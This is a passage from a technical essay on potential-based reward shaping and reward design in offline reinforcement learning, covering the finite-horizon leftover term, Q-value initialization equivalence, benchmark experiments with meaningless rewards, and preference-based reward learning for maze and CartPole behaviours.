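γᵀ⁻ᵗΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_t).

The second term is the same for every recording that passes through s_t, but the first depends on where the recording stops. In the corridor, one recording goes from 1 to 2 and stops, so its return is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Another goes from 1 to 0 and stops, so its return is −1. AWR with β = 1 chooses the forward step 86% of the time with shaping and 50% without it.

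The agent does learn something from the potential here, but by accident. The leftover term changes the task so that each recording is rewarded with the potential of its last state. In this corridor, the change happens to help because recordings that end nearer the goal get more weight.

The leftover term also depends on the length of the recording, and not always in a sensible way. Suppose two recordings start in the same state and end in state 3, one after 2 steps and the other after 10. If Φ(3) = 3, the leftover terms are 2.43 and 1.05, which favors the short recording. Subtracting 4 from every potential, so that Φ(3) = −1, changes them to −0.81 and −0.35, which favors the long one. Over an infinite horizon, subtracting a constant from the potential would not change the policy.

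This also explains why constant rewards can teach an agent to prolong or shorten its episodes. According to Müller and Kudenko, paying c at every step is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 everywhere, so the shaping reward at each step is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. Over an infinite horizon, such a reward doesn't change the policy. It changes the policy only because episodes end while the potential is still −10.

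*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term can make an agent prefer the worse of two goals. Suppose that from one state an agent can enter goal 1, which gives a reward of 0, or goal 2, which gives 100, and that the potentials are 1,000 at goal 1 and 10 at goal 2. Leaving out the starting state's potential, which is the same for both, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for goal 1 and 100 + 10γ for goal 2, so the agent prefers goal 1 for any γ above 10/99. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whatever state a trajectory ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another trajectory.

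With this correction, the last step of each recording subtracts everything the agent has gained. In the corridor, both recorded actions at 1 then have a return of 0 − 1 = −1, so AWR gives them equal weight and the preference for going forwards disappears.

The potential at a cut-off should be zero only if the algorithm also assumes that nothing comes afterwards. Grześ makes this assumption by taking the value of the last state to be zero as well, as at the end of an episode. An algorithm that bootstraps to stitch recordings together instead continues from the last state of one recording into another. Suppose that the step from 3 to 4 is back in the data, so that the goal indicator works. The recording from 0 to 2 stops at 2, so zeroing the potential there changes the shaping reward for the step from 1 to 2 from 0.8 to −1. The algorithm still adds the discounted shaped value of state 2, which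 is 0.9 × (0.9 − 2) = −0.99, so going forwards is worth −1.99. Pacing between 1 and 0 for ever is worth −1, so the agent turns back, although the data contain the whole route to the goal.

A dataset may contain states with no recorded action, and the algorithm then needs a rule to assign them values. This rule, rather than the task, can determine which way the agent prefers to go. If state 3 is such a state and the rule gives it value v, going forwards from state 1 is worth −1 + 0.81(v + 3). At v = −3, the value implied by an infinite horizon, the agent is indifferent. At v = 0, it goes forwards. A pessimistic rule might assume the lowest recorded reward, −1, at every future step. That makes v = −10, and the agent avoids the state closest to the goal.

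*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) avoids these complications by not shaping rewards at all. It uses offline learning to control a harness, the program around a language model that decides the model's next step, such as retrieving information or drafting, checking or submitting an answer. Each recorded execution has a final score G. The algorithm imitates all the decisions in an execution with the weight exp((G − Ḡ)/β), where Ḡ is the average score for the same task. The paper proves a version of the invariance theorem for episodes of fixed length, with a potential of zero at the last step, and then sets all the potentials to zero. This loses nothing if all executions of a task start in the same state, because shaping would change every score for the task by the same amount, and subtracting the average would cancel the change.

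Yi and Song use a one-step counterexample to explain why they don't reward checks directly. Submitting scores 1 and checking scores 0, so any bonus above 1 for checking makes checking the best action. After training on final scores alone, their controller checked before submitting in 113 of 1,080 test episodes, compared with 1 before training. It could learn this because some executions of a task scored better than others. If all executions of each task had scored the same, the training would have been plain imitation. The result is harder to interpret for programming tasks, where the average score rose from 0.712 to 0.812, because the scoring procedure also evaluated checking.

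### Shaping as a choice of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) offers another explanation of why shaping has no lasting effect. It compares two learners that use Q-learning, a basic form of bootstrapping. One starts from some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward F. The other receives no shaping, but starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to each entry for state s. If both see the same experiences in the same order, they make identical changes to their tables, because F and the difference in starting values each contribute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every update.

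The two tables therefore differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that depends only on the differences between action values gives the same behaviour with either table. Online, the two learners must behave the same way to keep having the same experiences, whereas offline the fixed dataset gives them the same experiences anyway.

Training to convergence erases the effect of the starting values, at least when the algorithm bootstraps only from recorded actions, but stopping early preserves some of it. With zero reward, if the unshaped learner starts from Φ, then after n full sweeps through the data its Q-value for a recorded action is γⁿ times the highest potential reachable in n recorded steps starting with that action. In the corridor with the extra step back from 3 to 2, the values of going forwards and back from state 1 are 1.8 and 0 after one sweep, and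 2.43 and 0.81 after two. After three sweeps both are 1.458, so the learner no longer prefers going forwards. After each sweep, the shaped learner has the same differences between action values as the unshaped learner.

This is the same leftover term, with the number of sweeps n in place of the length of the recording. A learner stopped early behaves as if the world ended after n steps and gave a final reward equal to the potential at that point. When γ is 0.99, the factor γⁿ that scales this effect is still 0.37 after 100 sweeps, and falls to 0.00004 after 1,000. A shaped reward could therefore appear to help on data that contains no successes only because training ended too soon. One could check this by training for longer and seeing whether the advantage fades.

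The fading does not apply to unrecorded actions, because their entries in a value table never change. If a shaped learner starts from zero and bootstraps only from recorded actions, the entries for recorded actions in state s move to −Φ(s), while those for unrecorded actions stay at 0. A positive potential therefore makes unrecorded actions look better than recorded ones, and a negative potential makes them look worse. An algorithm that rules out unrecorded actions removes this effect too.

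These results are exact only when values are stored in a table. Wiewiora left open whether they extend to continuous states, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks, where updating one state's value also changes the values of others.

Initial Q-values strongly affect online learning because they determine what the agent tries first. In a 25 by 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true value function as the potential, which should give the best possible guidance. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or at −1, it still had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. An offline agent learns from fixed data and does not explore, so shaping cannot help it by guiding exploration.

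Shaping can still make learning faster or more accurate when the goal is in the data. If Φ is close to the true value function, the shaped values are close to zero and the immediate rewards separate good actions from bad ones. The network then does not have to propagate a faint signal back from a goal a thousand steps away. This improvement depends on having a good potential, and the theorem does not guarantee it because it concerns only which policies are optimal. Venugopal and colleagues derive their shaped reward from the dataset itself and prove a separate optimality theorem for it.

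### Rewards that add information

If the recordings never reach the goal, a useful reward has to rank policies that the goal indicator ranks equally. A reward equal to minus the distance to the goal does this. Suppose the reward for each step in the shortened corridor, again with the step back from 3 to 2, is minus the number of steps remaining to the goal. Going forwards from state 1 is then worth −15.3, and going back is worth −19.1. The agent goes to state 3 and then moves back and forth between 3 and 2, because the recordings don't include the step into the goal.

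The potential-based reward in the table used the same distances, apart from a constant, but it rewarded getting closer to the goal and penalized moving away. Using minus the distance as the reward instead favors being close. That defines a new task, staying near the goal, and the best policy for it is good for the original task only to the extent that the distances are right.

Errors in a potential do much less harm than errors in a reward, as long as a real goal reward exists. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked small vision language models, which process both images and text, to judge which of two images better matched a goal, and trained a potential on the answers. They could tolerate mistakes because a bad potential slows learning without changing the optimal policy, whereas a reward trained directly on the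 same answers could teach the wrong behaviour. Their agents learned online and received a reward of 1 from the environment whenever they succeeded. If a dataset contains no success, the guarantee still holds but is useless, because every policy is optimal under a reward of zero.

The clinical paper *medR* (2026) similarly argues that preserving the optimal policy is desirable only if the original reward already defines the ideal behaviour. In its setting, offline learning from patient data, that reward is based on mortality. The paper still treats potential functions as indicators of a patient's condition, but uses them to design the reward itself.

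Some rewards that are not potential-based are riskier than others. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes a bonus that the agent can collect once, for reaching a milestone, from one that it can collect at every step. Either can change which trajectory is best, but a bonus at every step can also make the agent prolong the episode, as the bicycle's reward did.

Sometimes a repeated bonus is the right choice. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that a simple bonus did less damage when the task was to balance a pole on a cart, where the agent should continue for as long as possible. A clearer example is the task of circling a maze counter-clockwise, which Shin and colleagues taught with a reward learned from people's preferences. From a given starting state, potential-based shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), whether the agent circles counter-clockwise, circles clockwise or stands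 still. To teach circling, the reward must make repeated laps increase the return, which potential-based shaping rules out.

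## Experiments that replace the true reward with a meaningless one

The choice between a goal indicator and a shaped reward matters only if the reward affects what an algorithm learns, and on some datasets it has little effect. Shin and colleagues tested this by training AWR on each of 17 D4RL datasets with the true reward, with the dataset's average reward at every step, and with zero at every step. Each score is the mean of three training runs that differ only in their random seeds.

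Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot and halfcheetah is a two-legged one. Both earn reward for moving forward. Their "random" recordings come from an untrained policy, "medium" ones from a partly trained policy and "expert" ones from a fully trained policy. "Medium-replay" contains the recordings an agent made while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert recordings. In the Flow tasks, the agent controls traffic, and in Kitchen, a robot arm handles a kettle, a microwave and other objects.

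| Dataset | Agent acting at random | Zero everywhere | Average everywhere | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 160.3 | 57.7% |
| Flow-ring-random | −166.2 | −44.3 | −42.9 | −42.5 | 0.3% |
| Halfcheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
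| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | −285.8 | 3830.2 | 3934.7 | 4138.2 | 4.6% |
| Halfcheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5% |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | −285.8 | 560.5 | 401.7 | 669.9 | 11.4% |
| Halfcheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-random | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 | 123.3 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 18.3 | 954.6 | 1127.4 | 1045.6 | 0.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |
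| Hopper-medium-expert | 18.3 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 623.0 | 1.2% |
| Hopper-expert | 18.3 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 571.7 | 0.0% |
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |
| Kitchen-mixed | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |
| Kitchen-partial | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0% |

In Maze2D-medium, an agent trained without a meaningful reward does worse than one that acts at random. On hopper-medium, an agent trained on the average reward scores slightly higher than one trained on the true reward, and an agent trained on zero reward still gets most of the true-reward score.

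The degradation percentage is

100 × max(T − M, 0) / (T − m),

where T is the score with the true reward, and M and m are the highest and lowest of the other three scores. For Maze2D-medium this gives (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. Shin and colleagues kept five datasets for their later experiments: the two mazes, Flow-merge, halfcheetah-random, which only just reached their threshold of 20%, and Kitchen-complete.

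The evidence for Kitchen-complete is very weak. The formula gives zero with the printed scores, because zero reward does as well as the true reward. Unrounded scores of 0.33 and 0.25 would give 25%, but a gap that small means little with three seeds. Rounding cannot explain the printed 16.7% for Kitchen-mixed, because the average reward clearly beat the true reward.

### A dataset can look insensitive because the algorithm is weak

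Shin and colleagues repeated the test with CQL and with two algorithms that keep the policy close to the recorded actions, BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) and BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). In Maze2D-medium, BCQ and CQL show the same pattern as AWR. Both score about 107 with the true reward and less than 35 without it. BEAR scores only 18.6 even with the true reward, so its score has little room to fall.

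On halfcheetah-medium-replay, replacing the true reward with zero lowers AWR's score by less than a tenth, while CQL's falls from 5,603 to −512. The true reward also helps CQL far more than AWR on halfcheetah-random, where CQL scores 3,141 and AWR scores 11. An algorithm can therefore seem not to need the true reward because it makes poor use of it.

This also affects Shin and colleagues' conclusion that a trivial reward often gives expert performance on expert data because offline algorithms resemble behaviour cloning. AWR is poor evidence for that conclusion, since its score of 468 on halfcheetah-expert is far below expert level. BEAR is better evidence, scoring 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward.

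Imitation does not explain why AWR does better with the average reward than with zero on all five hopper datasets in the table. A hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot earns 1 for every step it stays up, so the average reward is positive. With a positive constant reward, AWR gives more weight to actions that begin long recordings, and in hopper those are the actions that keep the robot upright. Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, and the average reward does better than zero on only three of the five datasets. With three seeds this is suggestive at best, but a much larger experiment found the same dependence on episode length.

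### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues discovered the effect independently and learned of the earlier paper only after submitting their own. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, IQL, CQL, PSPI and the decision transformer. PSPI is provably pessimistic, like ATAC, and the decision transformer predicts the next action from the recent past and a requested return. They replaced the true reward with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, or with the true reward's negative. For the hopper, the negated reward penalises staying upright and moving forward.

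These are ATAC's scores on some of the D4RL datasets, averaged over ten seeds and scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Walker2d is a two-legged robot whose episodes, like the hopper's, end when it falls.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
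| Walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

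On hopper-medium, the algorithm scores higher with each meaningless reward than with the true one. All of these scores are almost 40 points above behaviour cloning, so the algorithm must be doing something other than imitation. IQL, however, does behave like an imitator here, since it scores 53.1 with zero reward, almost exactly the cloning score.

### The survival instinct

Li and colleagues call their explanation the "survival instinct", and it begins with the algorithm's pessimism. If every recorded reward is zero, the data still don't show that an unrecorded step would also have zero reward, so a pessimistic algorithm assumes a lower one. Their settings for ATAC allowed value estimates as low as −200 at a discount factor of 0.99.

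Suppose that a policy receives the full penalty of 200 when it leaves the data. With zero rewards, a policy that never leaves has a value of 0, while one that leaves after 100 steps has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (−200), or about −73. The value rises the later the policy leaves and is highest if it never does. This holds even if every recorded step has a reward of −1. Never leaving then has a value of −100, and leaving after n steps has a value of −100 − 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which is always lower.

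Suppose the data collectors stop recording whenever the robot falls. The data then contains no actions after a fall, and bootstrapping passes the fall's low value back to the actions that led to it. The algorithm learns to avoid falling even though the reward doesn't depend on falling. A behaviour-cloned policy also takes recorded actions, but it is trained without regard to where they lead, so it may follow a recording that ends in a fall.

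Li and colleagues express this as a constrained problem. Let c(s, a) be 1 if action a never appears in state s in the dataset, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward is in the data, subject to the discounted sum of c being zero, even though this constraint is not in its code.

The smallest example is a five-by-five grid with a key and some lava. The dataset holds 100 identical recordings of the best route to the key and 400 identical recordings that run into the lava and stop there. An agent that reaches the key can stay with it until the episode ends after 20 steps. Behaviour cloning imitates the majority, runs into the lava and earns −1.19. A pessimistic form of value iteration earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is trained with the true, zero, random or negated rewards. This algorithm keeps separate values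 for each time step, and only the recordings that reach the key contain actions for all 20 steps.

Algorithms do tend to stay within the data, but a separate experiment showed that this is far from guaranteed in practice. Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe transition from 16 datasets of a safety benchmark and trained ATAC on the rest, this time with the true reward. The agents stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets and exceeded it on the other seven, including all four in which the robot had to circle.

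### Positive data bias

Staying within the data is only useful if the data make it so. Let J(π) be the true expected return of policy π, and π\* the best policy. For a possibly wrong reward r̃, let Π(r̃, δ) be the policies that come within δ of the best constrained return under r̃ and whose discounted total of c is at most δ. Li and colleagues call a dataset 1/ε-positively biased for a class of rewards if

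J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ ε + O(δ)

for every r̃ in the class, every δ ≥ 0 and every π in Π(r̃, δ). In words, any policy that stays in the data and does well by the wrong reward must also do nearly as well as possible by the true one.

The bias is infinite if the data come from an optimal policy, because the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. Data from poor policies can also have this bias if longer recordings are closer to optimal, which Li and colleagues call length bias. In hopper-medium, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length.

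To estimate the bias, they train an algorithm with the three meaningless rewards and compute

J\* / max(J\* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0),

where J\* is an estimate of the best return and the other three are the true returns of the trained agents. Taking J\* as 100, ATAC's scores give 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. CQL's lowest score on hopper-medium is 36.9, which gives only 1.6, so the estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. It also requires measuring true returns, which someone who lacks a reward may be unable to do.

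For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tested up to four degrees of pessimism in trial runs and chose the one that gave the best score under the true reward. They then trained new agents with that setting. Their successes with meaningless rewards therefore show what is possible with good settings, but a user without the true reward would not know which settings those were.

### Where meaningless rewards fail

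The medium-replay datasets come from many different policies and so contain several ways of staying upright. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI keeps the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps with the true, zero and negated rewards, but it scores 101.4 with the true reward, 32.4 with zero and 31.0 with the negated one. Standing still would score about 31, since each upright step adds 1 to the return and a score of 100 corresponds to a return of about 3,200. The agent trained with the zero or negated reward therefore stays upright without doing the task. On walker2d-medium-replay, PSPI falls from 84.9 with the true reward to 69.9, 68.1 and 56.2 with the zero, random and negated ones.

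IQL's and CQL's scores drop much more on these datasets, but most of the drop may come from deleted data rather than from the reward. With zero reward on hopper-medium-replay, IQL scores 16.5 and CQL 1.9, compared with 61.0 and 79.7 with the true reward. When Li and colleagues used meaningless rewards, they also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, because an algorithm could otherwise treat the end of an episode as a safe place to stay. In a control run with the true reward and the same deletions, IQL scored 6.1 and CQL 4.4. ATAC and PSPI still scored about 99 with the same control, so their losses under meaningless rewards do come from the reward.

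Halfcheetah has no length bias because its episodes never end early. Agents trained with meaningless rewards mostly do no better than behaviour cloning on the medium and medium-replay datasets. The effect is larger on medium-expert, where ATAC's score halves with zero reward, ending 21 points below cloning, and IQL's drops from 94.8 to 56.5. Good and mediocre recordings both last 1,000 steps, so favouring survival doesn't help an agent pick out the good ones.

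CQL is an exception on this dataset, scoring 81.2 with zero reward and 75.2 with the true reward, although it drops to 42.4 with the negated reward. The decision transformer scores between 78 and 81 whichever reward is used. Because it does not explicitly maximise return, these similar scores do not show that the dataset makes the reward unnecessary.

On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scores 2.2 with every reward, including the true one. CQL scores 30.7 with the true reward and between −5.4 and 1.0 with the others, so an algorithm can use the true reward to learn better behavior from this dataset. Meaningless rewards work consistently well only on halfcheetah-expert, as expected for data that are good throughout.

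### Choosing datasets that need a reward

Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding and designed their tests around it. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided D4RL because agents trained on wrong rewards can score well there. They recorded new data in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. One set of recordings came from agents that were still learning.

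Reward quality matters a great deal on most of these datasets. IQL closes a box in 93% of attempts with the true reward, but in 10% with a standard reward model trained on 500 preference labels. For pressing a button from above, the figures are 88% and 10%. Opening a drawer is an exception, at 100% and 98%. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same datasets, on the grounds that agents cannot learn these tasks from random or constant rewards. It cites the survival instinct as the reason for choosing datasets with this property.

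In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained IQL on 12 D4RL datasets with rewards learned from a limited number of preference queries. Averaged over the datasets, several ways of learning the reward led to similarly good policies, which matched those trained with the true reward or did slightly worse. On any dataset where a meaningless reward would do as well, such a result is weak evidence that the learned rewards are good.

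### Does this make shaped rewards unnecessary?

Shaping a reward is pointless for hopper-medium and the expert datasets, at least with a suitable algorithm, because an agent can learn from a reward of zero. The same is nearly true of walker2d-medium, where ATAC loses only about ten points with zero reward. Shaping may still be useful for Maze2D, Flow-merge, the two medium-replay datasets and halfcheetah-medium-expert, where zero reward is not enough.

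No experiment is needed to show that a reward of zero cannot produce the right policy for every goal in Maze2D. The recordings show trips between random points, and this reward leads to the same policy whichever point the user wants to reach. The same is true of any dataset that could serve several tasks, including the open-maze recordings that Shin and colleagues later used to teach circling in both directions.

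But an agent can need an informative reward to learn from a dataset without needing a shaped one. The score of 134.6 in Maze2D-medium came from training with the true reward, which depends on the distance to the goal, and the replacement test did not include a goal indicator. The locomotion tasks reward speed at every step, and Meta-World's true rewards give credit for progress such as grasping an object. All these experiments compare an informative reward with a meaningless one, so they cannot separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of having any informative reward.

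The Meta-World experiments of Li and colleagues seem more relevant to the question because the tasks have goals. For each of 15 tasks, they made 10 recordings with a scripted controller and 100 with a noisy version of it, then tested the agents on new goal positions. When inserting a peg, ATAC succeeds in 82% of attempts with the true reward, 88% with a reward of zero and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. The results vary by task. When opening a drawer, ATAC's success rate drops from 72% with the true reward to 35% with a reward of zero, while behaviour cloning succeeds in 88% of attempts.

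These data include successes and mark them. Li and colleagues changed the benchmark so that an episode ends with a terminal flag when the robot reaches the goal, while failed attempts run for 500 steps and time out. To a pessimistic algorithm, a flagged ending is worth 0 and a time-out leads outside the data, so the flag separates success from failure much as a goal indicator would, even though the reward column is empty. Li and colleagues note that without the flag all recordings would last 500 steps and there would in general be no positive bias. Removing the successful recordings would have the same effect, because no flags would remain.

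Results on the box-closing task depend heavily on the data. With the flagged data, ATAC closes the box in 20% of attempts when trained with the true reward and in 50% when trained with a reward of zero. Learning from the data that Choi and colleagues collected in the same benchmark requires a good reward.

The theory does not cover data without successes either, because it assumes that the dataset covers the optimal policy. An agent can still learn from fragments of the desired behaviour if that behaviour is itself a form of survival. The recordings in hopper-random last 22 steps on average, yet ATAC with the negated reward keeps the robot up for 959 steps. Its score of 30.5 is again roughly the score for standing still.

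If the recordings never reach the goal, the incentive to survive can even lead the agent away from it. For example, the shortened five-state corridor lacks the step from 3 to 4. With zero rewards again, a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 10 for leaving the data, state 3 has a value of −10 because it has no recorded action, and going forwards from state 1 has a value of −8.1. Moving back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever has a value of 0, so the agent stays at the end of the corridor farthest from the goal.

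Adding a recorded step from 3 back to 2 removes this pull, because the agent can then stay near the goal without leaving the data.

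## Teaching behaviours that no recorded trajectory completes

When nobody can write down a suitable reward, a person can often still tell which of two recordings looks more like the desired behaviour. Shin and colleagues used such comparisons to teach the behaviours that their argument for shaped rewards depends on. Their method, Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL), needs no new trials, because the person only compares replays from the dataset. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), already included the argument for shaped rewards, but not scores for the pole-balancing tasks or a study with outside participants.

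### From comparisons to a policy

OPRL cuts the recordings into short segments and groups them in pairs. It then trains seven neural networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, to assign a reward r̂(s) to every state. Each network predicts the person's choice between segments A and B with the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R̂(B)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))),

where R̂ is the sum of the predicted rewards over a segment. If the sums are 1 for A and 3 for B, the network gives B a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the person's actual answers become as probable as possible. One answer about a whole segment therefore changes the rewards of all the states in it.

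OPRL also uses the seven networks to choose its questions. If a fraction p of them predicts that the person will prefer A, their disagreement is p(1 − p), which is 0 when they all agree and 0.245 when they split four to three. OPRL searches random pairs for the one with the highest disagreement, asks the person about it, retrains the networks and repeats. After the last question, it labels the dataset with the learned reward and trains a policy, usually with AWR.

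Disagreement can be misleading because it can be high even when every network is unsure. If four networks give A a 51% chance and three give it 49%, the split is as even as it can be. Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is close to zero in this example and large only when confident predictions conflict.

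Shin and colleagues first tested OPRL on existing tasks, using answers simulated from the true reward. In Maze2D-medium, OPRL used 5 random pairs and then 10 pairs chosen by disagreement. Scores were scaled so that acting at random gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100. Policies trained with AWR averaged 86.4 with disagreement and 71.6 with random questions. Much of this difference seems to come from a single bad run. The interquartile means, which give less weight to the best and worst of the three runs, were 91.4 and 90.6. If both kinds of average describe the same runs, the worst run with random questions did no better than acting at random, while the middle one scored about 110. With CQL instead of AWR, the mean scores were only 33.1 for disagreement and 41.1 for random questions.

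### Detours, orbits and spinning poles

One of the new tasks adds a forbidden region to the middle of Maze2D-medium. After 25 questions chosen by disagreement, the agent reached the goal by a longer route around the region. The evidence is a plot of the agent's trajectories, without a count of how often it entered the region.

The open-maze recordings show a simulated robot travelling between random points on a five-by-three grid. Shin and colleagues used them to teach five behaviours: circling counter-clockwise, circling clockwise, tracing a "2", tracing a "Z" and staying near the top. One author answered the questions for counter-clockwise circling.

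The remaining tasks use CartPole, in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a track. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories of 200 steps under random control. They removed the usual rule that ends an episode when the pole tips too far, so the pole could swing below the track and the cart could move out of view. They then taught one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counter-clockwise. Each score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent shows the behaviour with the cart in view.

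| Behaviour | Random recordings | Policy learned with OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.07 | 111.35 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.39 | 128.20 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.12 | 190.37 |

The balancing score rose almost fivefold, but the pole was still out of position, or the cart out of view, on nearly half the steps. The spinning scores are harder to interpret because they count every step on which the pole moves in the right direction. A pole that swings back and forth without going over the top would count as spinning clockwise half the time. The two spinning scores for the random recordings add up to 143.5, which is roughly how long the cart stayed in view. The clockwise policy scored less than that, so on some steps the cart must have been out of view or the pole must have been swinging back.

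The two spinning tasks are mirror images, and the recordings are almost symmetric, yet the learned policies differ by 62 steps. The standard errors, 0.14 and 1.43 steps, are far too small to explain this gap. The result probably depends a good deal on the particular questions or on chance in training.

Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot study with six participants. Each person compared 100 random pairs of segments from Maze2D-medium to teach the agent a goal location, and also taught the counter-clockwise orbit in the open maze. Fifteen answers chosen by disagreement from the pooled 600 produced a maze score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 44.8 for an agent acting at random. The human answers therefore closed about 87% of the gap between random behaviour and the true reward. Fifteen answers drawn at random from the same pool produced a score of 122.5. When they used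 each person's answers separately, random selection was slightly better on average, at 119.8 against 117.3. They suggest that active selection of questions helps only when the pool is large.

All six participants successfully taught the orbit, judging by plots of the resulting trajectories. This is good evidence that ordinary people can teach a behaviour that nobody recorded from start to finish, but much weaker evidence that they needed a shaped reward to do it. The main text and appendix include neither a policy trained with a goal classifier on any of the new tasks nor a score for the orbits, such as laps per episode.

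For CartPole, such a comparison would have been easy. The condition used for scoring balance, that the pole is within 24 degrees of upright and the cart is in view, could serve as an indicator. It holds on about 23,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps, so many steps would be rewarded. An indicator for either direction of spin would equal 1 on more than a third of the steps. No recording shows the pole balanced throughout, but many contain a few steps of balancing, and a reward of 1 for each of those steps would already encourage the agent to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. These indicators would not capture everything the supervisor wanted, which included keeping the cart near the middle and spinning the pole fast.

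### A goal with a forbidden short cut

In the maze with the forbidden region, a goal indicator fails because it omits the instruction to avoid that region. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, the fifth and sixth of which land in the forbidden region, and the detour takes 16. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.9⁹, or 0.387, for the direct route and 0.9¹⁵, or 0.206, for the detour. The agent takes the direct route because its return is higher.

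A second indicator fixes this. If it subtracts c for every step into the region, the direct route's return falls by (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵)c, or about 1.25c, so the detour is better whenever c exceeds 0.146. The combined reward counts as shaped under the definition used here, but the designer only has to mark the region, without grading the agent's progress or measuring distances.

One can also keep the plain goal indicator and change where episodes end. If entering the region ends the episode with no further reward, the direct route returns 0 and the detour still returns 0.206. This works only when the indicator's values are 1 and 0. With values of 0 and −1, the agent would head straight for the forbidden region, because ending the episode early avoids further negative rewards. Entering the region on the fifth step returns −4.1, while the whole detour returns −7.9.

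Both repairs require the dataset to contain the steps of the detour, as recordings of trips between random points in a maze should. Preferences have the same requirement, but the supervisor does not have to describe the region, which may take considerable work if they recognise bad routes but cannot say exactly where they begin.

### Checkpoints for an orbit

Orbiting is a better argument against goal indicators, because reaching a particular position doesn't complete an orbit. Consider a ring of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7 counter-clockwise. The dataset contains counter-clockwise trips from 0 to 3, 2 to 5, 4 to 7 and 6 to 1, and the same four trips in reverse. Each trip covers only three of the eight steps in a lap.

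A reward of 1 for entering cell 0 does not teach the agent to circle. If the episode continues, the agent can step back and forth between 0 and 1 and collect the reward on every second step. If the episode ends at cell 0, the agent takes the shortest path there.

The indicator works if the state also records how far round the agent has gone. With checkpoints at cells 0, 2, 4 and 6, the state can store the last checkpoint the agent passed in the correct order. The stored value changes from 0 to 2 only when the agent enters cell 2, from 2 to 4 only when it enters cell 4, and so on. The reward is 1 when the agent enters cell 0 with the stored value at 6, and 0 otherwise. Entering cell 0 this way completes a lap and resets the stored value to 0. This reward is a goal indicator on the enlarged state.

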